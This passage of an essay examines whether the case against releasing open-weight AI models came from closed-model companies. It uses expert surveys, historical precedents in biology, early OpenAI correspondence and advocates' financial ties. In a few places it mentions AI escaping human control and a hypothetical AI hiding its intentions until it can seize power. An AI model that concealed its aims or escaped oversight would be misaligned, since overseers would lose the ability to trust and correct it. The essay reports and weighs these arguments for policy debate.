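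A rush of critical security flaws in widely used software followed, which some people named "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" might have been the wrong word. He described how the research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have had to get people to visit the site. Lambert expects an expensive period in which companies change how they work with software.

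So far this looks more like a sharp rise in a familiar kind of crime than like a nuclear explosion. Lambert says he is not a security expert, and a few months is a short trial. The result also does not apply to biology, where one successful attack could start a pandemic and there is no overnight patch. The nuclear comparison has held up worst in cybersecurity, where there is the most experience to judge it by, but it remains more plausible in biology.

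### Refusing, drawing a line and opening by degrees

People who urge restraint want at least three different policies. Hinton opposes publishing large models now. Bengio, Lessig and Seger accept most current releases but want future models above a certain threshold to be released only with strong evidence of safety. Others would widen access gradually.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for agreed thresholds for open release, safeguards that are harder to remove, and a society better prepared for misuse. It presents restraint partly as a way to preserve openness, warning that a single bad incident could turn the public against open models altogether.

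*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk" rather than on capability alone. A developer might give a capable model to vetted laboratories first and publish it later if nothing alarming turned up. The last stage would be as irreversible as any other open release, but the developer would have more evidence before taking that step.

The policies would also benefit closed-model companies to different degrees. Hinton's would help them most, because it would remove their free competitors at once. A threshold would help them only when open models reached it, and would help less if closed models above it had to meet equally strict conditions. Gradual release would still let open developers publish eventually. Bengio, Lessig and Seger did not ask for Hinton's policy, which is some evidence against the suspicion that advocates are serving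 incumbents.

Some people who accept the danger do not ask for restraint. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, treats the release of powerful open models as inevitable. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he asks safety researchers to develop safeguards that survive tampering. Hedlin thinks the United States should make safer open models a national priority, because otherwise the world will build on Chinese ones. He cites a July 2026 estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Any threshold would have to take effect within about that time.

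### Independent experts who favour openness

A fair count of independent experts has to include those who disagree with Hinton. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford are among the most careful. In 2024, they and 22 co-authors published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which set out how to demonstrate marginal risk, the risk that open models add. An analyst should name the threat, describe how serious it already is without open models, list the existing defences, show what open models add, assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and state any assumptions.

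They applied this to earlier studies of dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, and found that most had skipped steps. They concluded that nobody yet had enough evidence to say how much risk open models added in most of these areas. This did not show that the added risk was small, and models have become far more capable since 2024, but it put the burden of proof on anyone asking for a ban.

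Narayanan and Kapoor later added an argument about resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they doubted that governments could keep capable AI out of the wrong hands for long, since the knowledge spreads and the cost of matching a given model falls. They argued that a society relying on such control would be badly exposed when it failed. They preferred to strengthen the defences an attacker meets later, such as by screening DNA orders or fixing vulnerable software. This directly answers Hinton, because it treats the cost of training as a temporary barrier. Whether the approach succeeds depends on how fast people build the defences, and open models are improving in the meantime.

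These experts are not fully independent either. Some of the 2024 paper's co-authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face or GitHub, which all benefit from openness. Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, used to run public policy at Stability AI, a company known for its open image models. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people depend on services they cannot inspect, adapt or control, and argues that speculative risks are a poor reason to accept this. Brooks's former job at Stability AI is the same kind of reason to discount his views as Hinton's years at Google are to discount Hinton's, though probably not by much in either case.

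Many academics need open models for their work, since the owner of a closed model may change or withdraw it halfway through an experiment. Some scientists want more than downloadable weights. *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls for fully open models for science. Academics therefore have a professional interest in openness, although most will not lose any pay without it.

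Safety researchers share that interest. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, the speaker for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, said open models greatly help independent researchers and act as a check on concentrated power, but warned that people who want to misuse AI will pick whichever model is least protected. At Davos, Bengio discussed the future of AI with the computer scientists Yejin Choi and Eric Xing. The panel agreed on many faults of current systems but disagreed about open-source development, according to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*.

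Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has taken over the discussion and kept it shallow. This supports a version of the amplification claim that covers companies selling open models as well as those selling closed ones.

### Safety writers who decline to campaign

Several of the people most worried about AI have explained why they do not campaign hard against open weights. If safety arguments existed only to protect closed-model companies, we would expect these people to be campaigning against them.

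In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. Just afterward, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, considered the effect of publishing the weights of models that could give such help. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he estimated that this would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had these abilities.

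Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt put the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought that open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. He stressed how uncertain the estimate was, since it depends largely on how many halfway competent bioterrorists there are.

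He then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the yearly damage from the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. If these were the only considerations, he would consider such releases harmful.

But Greenblatt most fears that AI systems will escape human control, which he gave a roughly 30 per cent chance. He put the expected deaths, mainly from this, at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity. Open models let people outside the companies study how to keep AI under control, and they show the public what AI can do. He judged that the resulting reduction in the risk of losing control probably outweighed the deaths open models would cause, though he called those deaths "a large tax in blood".

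Greenblatt's conclusion depends on a very small effect. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so open weights would have to reduce that expected toll by only about one part in 16,000 to offset a year with 100,000 deaths. If they increased it by the same proportion, perhaps by helping more people build powerful AI, his argument would fail. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so a reader who doubts his judgment about its direction has no reason to accept his conclusion.

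In replies, others questioned the benefit to safety research. One commenter found almost no safety research that used the largest open models of the time, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, because researchers preferred much smaller ones. If so, a developer could hold back its biggest model and still give researchers most of what they need. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to move to larger models. Another reader complained that AI companies and employees with large shareholdings all happened to agree that open-source AI meant doom, although the post itself judged that the benefits of such releases probably outweighed the harms.

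Greenblatt would not campaign for these releases, given the deaths, but he thought that people worried about loss of control should not campaign against them either. Many people like open models, so these campaigners would lose allies. He thought they should hold companies to their own safety promises, and that developers should at least remove virology from the training data and push for better screening of DNA orders. He would change his mind about a model that could copy itself and survive on its own, speed up AI research by about half, or greatly accelerate the development of new bioweapons.

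Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reached a similar position by thinking about politics. In August 2026, after the technology companies' July letter, some supporters of open weights suspected the AI safety movement of leading the opposition. Alexander (2026) replied in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most safety organisations had "remained quietly neutral" and that he knew of none that made open weights the centre of its work. A few had proposed policies that would rule out powerful open models as a side effect. He belongs to the movement and knows it well, though he admitted he might have missed somebody.

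He said he was neutral because governments dislike preparing for disasters and overreact after one. He therefore thought political effort was worth spending in advance only on dangers that come without a smaller warning first. An AI system planning to seize power might hide its intentions until it was too late, so he would act on that danger early. Criminals using open models to break into computers would cause billions of dollars of damage, and then governments would step in. He expected the same with bioterrorism, because AI would make an attack twice as deadly before it made one a thousand times deadlier, and two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would be enough to cause a panic.

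Alexander himself raised the best objection, which is that bioterrorists are rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible. He thought it more likely that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would alert people anyway. Someone who finds this too hopeful has a good reason to side with Hinton. Alexander also worried that without open models people might enter the future as "corporate serfs", a fear close to Brooks's and very different from an incumbent's sales pitch.

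A November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, by a user named danielms, goes further in defending open models. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the urgent danger is AI that improves itself, that open models are not capable enough to do this, and that only the leading companies have the necessary computing power. He therefore wants governments to stop frontier development and sees no need to ban open weights. He has a commercial stake that favours this conclusion. He says at the top of the post that he works for a company that serves open-weight models, and stopping frontier development would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic far more than his employer.

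Hedlin says the gap between open and closed models is narrowing, Alexander says it has stayed at around six months for years, and danielms thinks it is probably widening. They are not all measuring the same thing, since danielms includes models that companies use internally but have not released. The difference matters especially to Alexander's argument, because he counts on those months as time to prepare.

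Greenblatt and Alexander's position is stronger evidence against the pure-capture explanation than another warning from Hinton would be. Both take catastrophic risk as seriously as anyone, have worked out what it implies for open weights, and recommend leaving open weights alone for now. Their position also makes it harder to claim that independent critics of open weights speak for a unified "safety community."

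### What the surveys found

Individual statements are flawed as evidence because people hear about them because of what they say. A survey comes closer to choosing experts before knowing their opinions. In spring 2023, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Fifty-one experts replied, about half of them company staff.

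One statement was that these developers should keep powerful models closed unless they could "demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe" to open-source them. Of the 51 respondents, 43 (84 per cent) agreed, 29 of them strongly. Seven disagreed, and one was neutral. Even so, only two of the 50 statements drew a higher share of disagreement.

The breakdown by employer is more useful for judging the capture charge. On a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, company staff averaged 1.24, academics 1.36 and people in civil society 1.27. Company staff were slightly the least supportive, when they should have been the most supportive if commercial interest were behind the support. They also gave the lowest average score, 1.08, to a statement that developers should strongly consider offering powerful models only through an online interface, which is how closed companies sell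 access. Academics averaged 1.44 on that statement and people in civil society 1.50.

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the groups were too small to rule out sizeable ones. On open-sourcing, the 25 company staff averaged 0.08 points below the 22 respondents from universities and civil society. Given the standard errors that Schuett and colleagues report, the true average for such company staff could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point higher than the other group's to 0.7 points lower. The company group could also include people from Meta, which publishes weights. The researchers chose company staff for their expertise in safety and governance, so these respondents may not share their sales departments' interests.

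The wording was easy to accept because respondents didn't have to say what "powerful" meant or what would demonstrate safety. Someone who thinks almost every model is safe enough to publish could agree with it, and so could someone who thinks none is. Schuett and colleagues suspected that such general phrasing raised agreement throughout the survey. They also admitted that their list of experts leaned towards people they knew and specialists in AI safety. Schuett and Dreksler also co-authored Seger's paper later that year, so the survey and the paper are not entirely independent evidence.

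In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

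The researchers then asked the experts to assume two protective measures: companies would keep such models proprietary and guard them against users trying to get round their safeguards, and governments would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. With both in place, the median estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, almost back to where it had started. Developers give up the first measure when they publish a model's weights, so these answers support restraint. But the estimate also assumes screening, which would work against users of open and closed models alike, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from keeping models closed.

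These are also guesses, because the experts had no record of similar epidemics to calibrate against. The median doesn't show how widely their estimates varied. Biosecurity experts spend their careers thinking about such attacks, which gives them knowledge that others lack but may also make them expect the worst.

Samples like these can show that support for restraint extends well beyond company employees, but not what share of all AI researchers or biologists hold that view, because the researchers did not draw experts at random from the whole profession in either case. A survey with many more machine-learning academics who use open models every day might have found a quite different majority.

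## Dated records: worry about open release before the companies had products

When researchers surveyed experts in 2023 about keeping powerful models closed, OpenAI was already selling access to closed models, so its interests could have coloured the answers. Older documents can avoid this problem, so they better test the claim that AI companies devised the safety arguments. OpenAI launched its first commercial service in June 2020, which let customers send requests to its language model GPT-3.

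A critic could fairly ask for earlier dates, because a company may have commercial plans long before it has a product. Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google four years later for a reported $400 million to $650 million, according to Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*. Evidence from before 2010 is therefore the least open to this objection, and most of it concerns biology.

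### Biologists and dangerous knowledge

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, but that the most dangerous kinds should wait.

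Berg's group asked for a halt to its own research and risked falling behind anyone who carried on. One of the signers, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, but Genentech depended on the techniques that the signers wanted to restrict. The scientists did have something else to gain, since Congress was less likely to impose rules on a profession that had already written its own. Asilomar is only a partial precedent for the dispute over weights, because the scientists there restricted experiments, not publication.

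By October 2005, government and university scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed some 50 million people, and the US health department had put its full genome in GenBank, a public online database. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) records that the inventor Ray Kurzweil called this "extremely dangerous" and wanted the data removed at once. On 17 October, he and Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made their protest in the *New York Times*. They argued that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon, and that publishing it was more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because a bomb-maker still has to find plutonium or enriched uranium.

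In a passage of the article that survives in the archives of the mailing list Politech, they suggested that scientists could still publish particular insights, such as which mutation helped make the virus so virulent, without publishing the full genome. Researchers who offered security assurances might still get the genome. Eighteen years later, Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors proposed something very similar for AI models.

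Kurzweil and Joy had no flu genome to sell, but they did have other interests. Kurzweil ran a technology company and had a new book out, *The Singularity Is Near*, as *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (2005) noted when the Council on Foreign Relations hosted him that November. Controversy in a national newspaper could have helped its sales. Joy had become a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which opened a $200 million fund for pandemic and biodefence companies a few months later. Public fear of a man-made pandemic could have helped that fund, although taking one genome offline would not have. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, had unanimously backed publication, and the genome stayed online.

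Six years later, in December 2011, the same board was more cautious and recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions of two bird flu studies but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version of the H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year.

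The board reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. It voted unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, and both appeared in full by the end of June. The revisions showed that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than the board had feared. Officials had also found no workable way to give the missing details only to the people who needed them, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace open weights with supervised access.

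The board's members were mostly university scientists and public-health specialists who would gain nothing if the papers stayed secret. The researchers who wanted to publish had more at stake, because their reputations depended on the results. Unlike closed AI companies, the people urging restraint in these disputes did not sell access to what they wanted withheld. They reasoned much as Geoffrey Hinton does, that publication can give a weapon to people who could never have developed it, and that nobody can take it back.

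### Bill Joy applies the argument to machines

Joy had connected biology with AI five years before the flu article. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, he argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large organisations, whereas genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) would mostly require knowledge. He warned that small groups, or even individuals, could then cause destruction that previously only states could cause, and that intelligent robots able to copy themselves might displace people. His remedy was "relinquishment", meaning giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

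He was then chief scientist at Sun, which made its money from increasingly powerful computers, so his argument did not promote its business. He had also written much of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that universities shared along with its source code, so he was arguing against the spirit of his best-known work, as Lawrence Lessig later did.

The relinquishment Joy proposed goes much further than keeping weights private. It would have shut down closed laboratories as well as open ones, which no incumbent could want. But Joy agrees with today's critics of open weights that danger spreads when a destructive technology depends on information anyone can copy, and he said so ten years before DeepMind was founded.

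### Alexander's objection to OpenAI

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told an interviewer that they wanted many people to have AI systems, so that the well-meaning majority could contain the occasional bad actor. Six days later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, published a long objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex.

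Alexander thought Musk and Altman were worrying about the wrong person. They had discussed what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used their technology, but he doubted that anybody could make a superintelligent AI do what they wanted. He proposed thinking about a race between two other characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his own for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and only wants to finish first.

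Dr. Amoral can build an AI faster than Dr. Good because he skips years of testing. Dr. Good's best hope is that the ablest researchers join him and give him a large enough lead to finish the tests. If he publishes his work as he goes, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the work, skip the tests and switch the machine on. Alexander concluded that under openness, the most careless person in the world determines how fast AI is developed.

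The argument depends on a "hard takeoff", a jump from feeble to superhuman AI too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. Alexander based his case for one on evolution. He estimated that it took 20 million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. If intelligence is mostly a matter of brain size once the basic design is in place, programmers who had built something as clever as a cow might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by multiplying that number by ten.

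He accepted that openness made sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control, since it would stop any one company from owning the only AI. But he didn't think this benefit was worth the risk. He wrote that governments break up monopolies, that Microsoft's dominance had not lasted, and that an AI able to defeat the US military before anyone noticed would already mean a hard takeoff. This is the hastiest part of the essay, because he assumes that a government would see the danger in time and be willing to act on it.

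Leading companies have made their models better by making them bigger, but each increase in scale has taken enormous amounts of computing power. In a 2026 footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander explained that he and others had objected to OpenAI's plan because they did not yet know about "compute, training, or scaling". They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anybody who got hold of one could become a leading laboratory. Instead, he wrote, people with an open model can use it but not improve on it. That slightly overstates the limit, since they can fine-tune the model, but they cannot train its successor without a great deal of money.

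At least one independent scientist raised the issue at the time. In March 2016 Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who wanted AI to be open source, replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He based his argument on the amount of computing that the first human-level AI would need, and he hoped to turn public opinion against large secret projects. Hibbard was closer than Alexander to being right about computing, but people inside the companies weren't necessarily better informed than Alexander. In February 2016 OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that big computing clusters helped but mattered less than powerful ideas, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

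Despite his mistake, Alexander's essay is still evidence that somebody outside the companies objected to openness on safety grounds in 2015. But the mistake weakens the link between his objection and the present dispute. He worried about publishing the designs for AI before anyone could control it, while the usual complaint about open weights is that criminals will misuse a finished model. That complaint comes more directly from Joy and Kurzweil. A critic could also say that the companies kept Alexander's conclusion after his reason for it no longer applied, while Alexander himself has become neutral.

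### Bostrom on the costs and benefits of openness

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote the first thorough academic treatment of the question. He circulated a technical report in 2016 and published the final version, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, in the journal *Global Policy* in May 2017. He used "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Like Alexander, he was not writing about weights in particular.

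Bostrom considered almost any increase in openness desirable in the near term, because free software and published ideas spread useful technology at little cost. He thought openness would make it less likely that a small group monopolised the benefits of advanced AI. He suspected that outside researchers would help more with safety than with performance, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. A developer that had promised to share its results would also give its rivals less reason to cut corners to win. Openness about safety techniques seemed to him "unambiguously good".

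He weighed all this against the danger of a closer race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose a finished AI needs another six months of work before anyone can control it reliably. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one whose rivals are a few weeks behind would lose its lead. The more rivals there are, the more likely at least one of them is to go ahead without the safeguards. The same applies to any safety measure that slows a system down. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can choose the safe one.

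He was frank about whom secrecy favours and gave a deliberately simple model of it in a footnote. In the model, building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with each idea at a rate *r* per year. A lone researcher working for *y* years has a probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding any given idea, and *p*^*k* of finding them all. For a team of *n* people who share ideas only with one another, the probabilities are *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) and *q*^*k*.

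With *ry* = 0.1, for example, the lone researcher has roughly a 10 per cent chance of finding each idea. If the AI needs three ideas, she succeeds about once in 1,160 attempts, while a team of ten succeeds about a quarter of the time, nearly 300 times as often. If other people have already published two of the ideas, the team is only six to seven times as likely to succeed as she is. Secrecy therefore increases the advantage of large teams, which someone writing on behalf of large companies would have had little reason to point out.

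Bostrom also considered a developer that starts open and closes later. This might capture the early benefits of openness and avoid the later danger, because the old results would have spread anyway by the end of the race. But he noted that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share advanced AI, and that guarantee was one of the main reasons to want openness.

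His conclusions were tentative. If the people alive today matter most, speed matters a great deal, since nearly 1 per cent of them die each year and advanced AI might save many. If future generations count equally, he thought that losing time for safety work probably mattered more. Nobody can measure most of the quantities involved, and his argument is little help in deciding what to do about a model that is years from superintelligence but good at hacking.

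### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders within about two weeks. In January 2016 Hassabis warned Musk by email that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous" and linked to the essay for some of the more obvious reasons. Early collections of the correspondence hid Hassabis's name, but Internal Tech Emails (2026), a newsletter that reproduces documents from court cases, published a version that names him, from the trial between Musk and Altman.

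Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues at 8:18 on the morning of 2 January. Sutskever replied at 9:06. He summarised the argument in Alexander's article that if a hard takeoff happens and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He did not dispute this. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, because the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits and not necessarily the science. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

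Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk had told Altman a few weeks earlier that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talent. Bostrom explains in his paper that laboratories can hire better people if they let researchers publish, because publications make researchers' names and raise their value to other employers. Self-interest was therefore a reason for OpenAI to be open in 2016, so a reader who discounts its later secrecy as self-serving should discount some of its early openness too.

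Alexander's essay prompted the clearest statement of OpenAI's plan to hold some things back, but the plan was older than the essay. In June 2015 Altman expected "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, and in November he proposed by-laws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. These emails slightly complicate the origin claim, because they show the founders of an AI laboratory discussing selective release before the best-known outsider wrote about it. The founders had no product to protect, but Altman had already said that he would like somebody other than Google to build advanced AI first.

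Hassabis had a more obvious interest. According to Digitpatrox, Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, told Musk a few months later that Google's policy staff wanted to talk to him because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong. The amplification claim describes cases like this, in which a blogger with no product made an argument and the head of a laboratory at a company that openness might hurt passed it to a competitor. But this was one private email, not a lobbying campaign, and Hassabis may well have believed the argument. Both conviction and Google's interest gave him a reason to send it, and the email doesn't show which he acted on.

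When Musk later sued OpenAI, complaining that it had abandoned its mission, OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's message to show that Musk had agreed to less openness from the start. The main text of its post quotes only the more flattering half of Sutskever's sentence, stopping just before the remark about recruitment. OpenAI did include the remark in the emails it released with the post, as VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* shows.

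### GPT-2 and the first withheld model

OpenAI put the plan into practice on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a piece of text in passable English. It published only a much smaller version at first, saying that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI worked with outside researchers to look for signs of misuse.

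Many academics were unimpressed by OpenAI's decision to delay the model's release. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also directed research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and of making the work harder for other scientists to reproduce. Others suspected a publicity stunt, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. Some researchers welcomed the delay as practice for when a model really was dangerous.

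The delay gained little time, because in August two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI published the original in November, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported a survey in which people rated the credibility of the models' writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the smaller version OpenAI had released in August scored 6.72, so by that measure the final release added little risk. The predicted flood of machine-written propaganda did not arrive in 2019. That does not make the original caution unreasonable, because OpenAI could not have known in February how the year would go.

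By then OpenAI had changed since Alexander criticised it. According to its own timeline, it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. In March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, it set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. The staged release therefore cannot be used as evidence of caution free from commercial interests. However, OpenAI gave the full model away nine months after announcing it, which would have been foolish if it had only wanted something to sell.

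OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently. It kept the weights private, offered access through its own service from June 2020, and began charging for it that October. Its stated reasons included that the income would pay for research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. The first reason is commercial, and the second is the argument about control that outsiders had been making for years. The dates show that OpenAI did not invent the safety argument, but also that the argument became more useful to OpenAI just as it acquired a product. Earlier documents cannot rule out that this made the company quicker to believe it.

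### The same circles

Some of the early writers knew the companies' founders, which makes them less independent than the dates suggest. Bostrom thanked DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for their comments on his paper. Alexander mentioned talking to people in the field before he wrote *Should AI Be Open?*, which the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's nonprofit, republished on its site. In January 2017 the institute held a conference at Asilomar, where Bostrom, Kurzweil, Musk and Hassabis sat on the same panel. Kurzweil had been working for Google since 2012.

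Alexander and Bostrom aren't independent of each other either. Alexander called his view "Bostromian" and sent readers to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the full argument, so the two count as little more than one source.

But the ideas seem to have passed mostly from the writers to the founders. Alexander noted that OpenAI's backers had read Bostrom, and he was puzzled that they had drawn the opposite conclusion about openness. He also told his readers that the backers' plan might help to end the human race, which he would not have done if friendship had made him their spokesman. Others used the same arguments against OpenAI. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* cites both Alexander and Bostrom in accusing the company of helping less careful competitors by sharing its results.

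DeepMind is the harder case because it was the laboratory that others were trying to catch in 2016, and its founders would have been pleased by Bostrom's conclusion that a leader needs a comfortable lead. They might have liked his other conclusions less. He wanted developers to be open enough for outsiders to supervise their plans and goals, and he noted that openness about capabilities would make it easier for a government to nationalise a leading project. The European Research Council, a public body, funded his work on the paper.

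Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Clopen AI* in August 2016 that people worried about AI safety disagreed with each other about openness, and that many of them had good reason to fear concentrating so much power in a few hands.

The objection does not apply to the biologists. Berg's letter appeared two years before Hassabis was born, and the board that tried to hold back the bird flu papers had no reason to favor an AI laboratory. These cases show that the general worry about publishing dangerous knowledge did not come from AI companies. The people who first applied that worry to OpenAI did know some of the founders, but the evidence of their independence is their writing, much of which the founders cannot have liked.

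## Financial and career records: how independent the advocates are

Shares, salaries and grants usually leave a record, so an advocate's financial ties are easier to check than a friendship with a company founder. Most of the best-known advocates of restraint have had money in AI at some point. The capture charge depends more on whether that money gives them a reason to want restrictions on open weights, and much of it does not.

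Hardly anyone has no commercial stake at all, because most pension funds own shares in Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Amazon. Suppose a professor has saved $1 million for retirement, with 5 per cent of it in Alphabet. If a ban on open weights raised Alphabet's value by 1 per cent, she would gain $500, which is too little to explain anyone's public views. Only stakes large enough to matter to their owner are worth checking.

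### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton made money from AI long before he began warning about it. In 2012 he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, set up DNNresearch, and Google bought it the next year for a reported $44 million. The company had no product, so Google was paying to hire the three of them. Hinton then worked at Google part-time for a decade.

The money Hinton received in 2013 doesn't depend on what happens to open weights now, but the value of any shares he still owns from his years at Google would. Only his own disclosures can settle whether he owns any, and a strict reader should assume that he does. Alphabet sells access to its closed Gemini models, and Google is reportedly one of Anthropic's largest private investors (Shultz, 2026, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*). Restrictions on open weights would probably raise the value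 of Alphabet shares a little, but the stricter regulation of all large AI companies that Hinton also wants could easily lower it more.

He left Google in May 2023, at 75, to speak more freely. He gave up less by leaving than someone in mid-career would have. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had forced out of its AI ethics team, complained that he had not spoken up during his years of influence there, even after the company ousted her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020 (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). Her criticism is fair, but it suggests that if his job at Google affected him at all, it kept him quiet.

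O'Brien also reports that Hinton has invested in Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. This is the clearest commercial stake he is known to have had since he started campaigning. Its effect on his views about open weights is hard to predict, because Cohere competes with free models but has also published the weights of some of its own. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the month after Hinton left Google, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called those debates an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space".

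Hinton has since publicly debated Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst, his former protégé, at Toronto Tech Week, where he said that big AI companies resist regulation just as oil companies do. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says AI companies resistant to “regulations with teeth”* records that he gave Frosst a pointed look as he said it. His willingness to criticize the company in public suggests that the value of his shares is not his main concern.

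Hinton has weaker ties to other organisations. He backed CuspAI, a start-up that uses AI to find carbon-capture materials, and Fortune (2024) reported that Meta planned to work with it. The planned partnership would have given him a slight reason to side with Meta, which was then publishing Llama's weights. He was also chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute, which The Logic describes as a cornerstone of Canada's national AI strategy.

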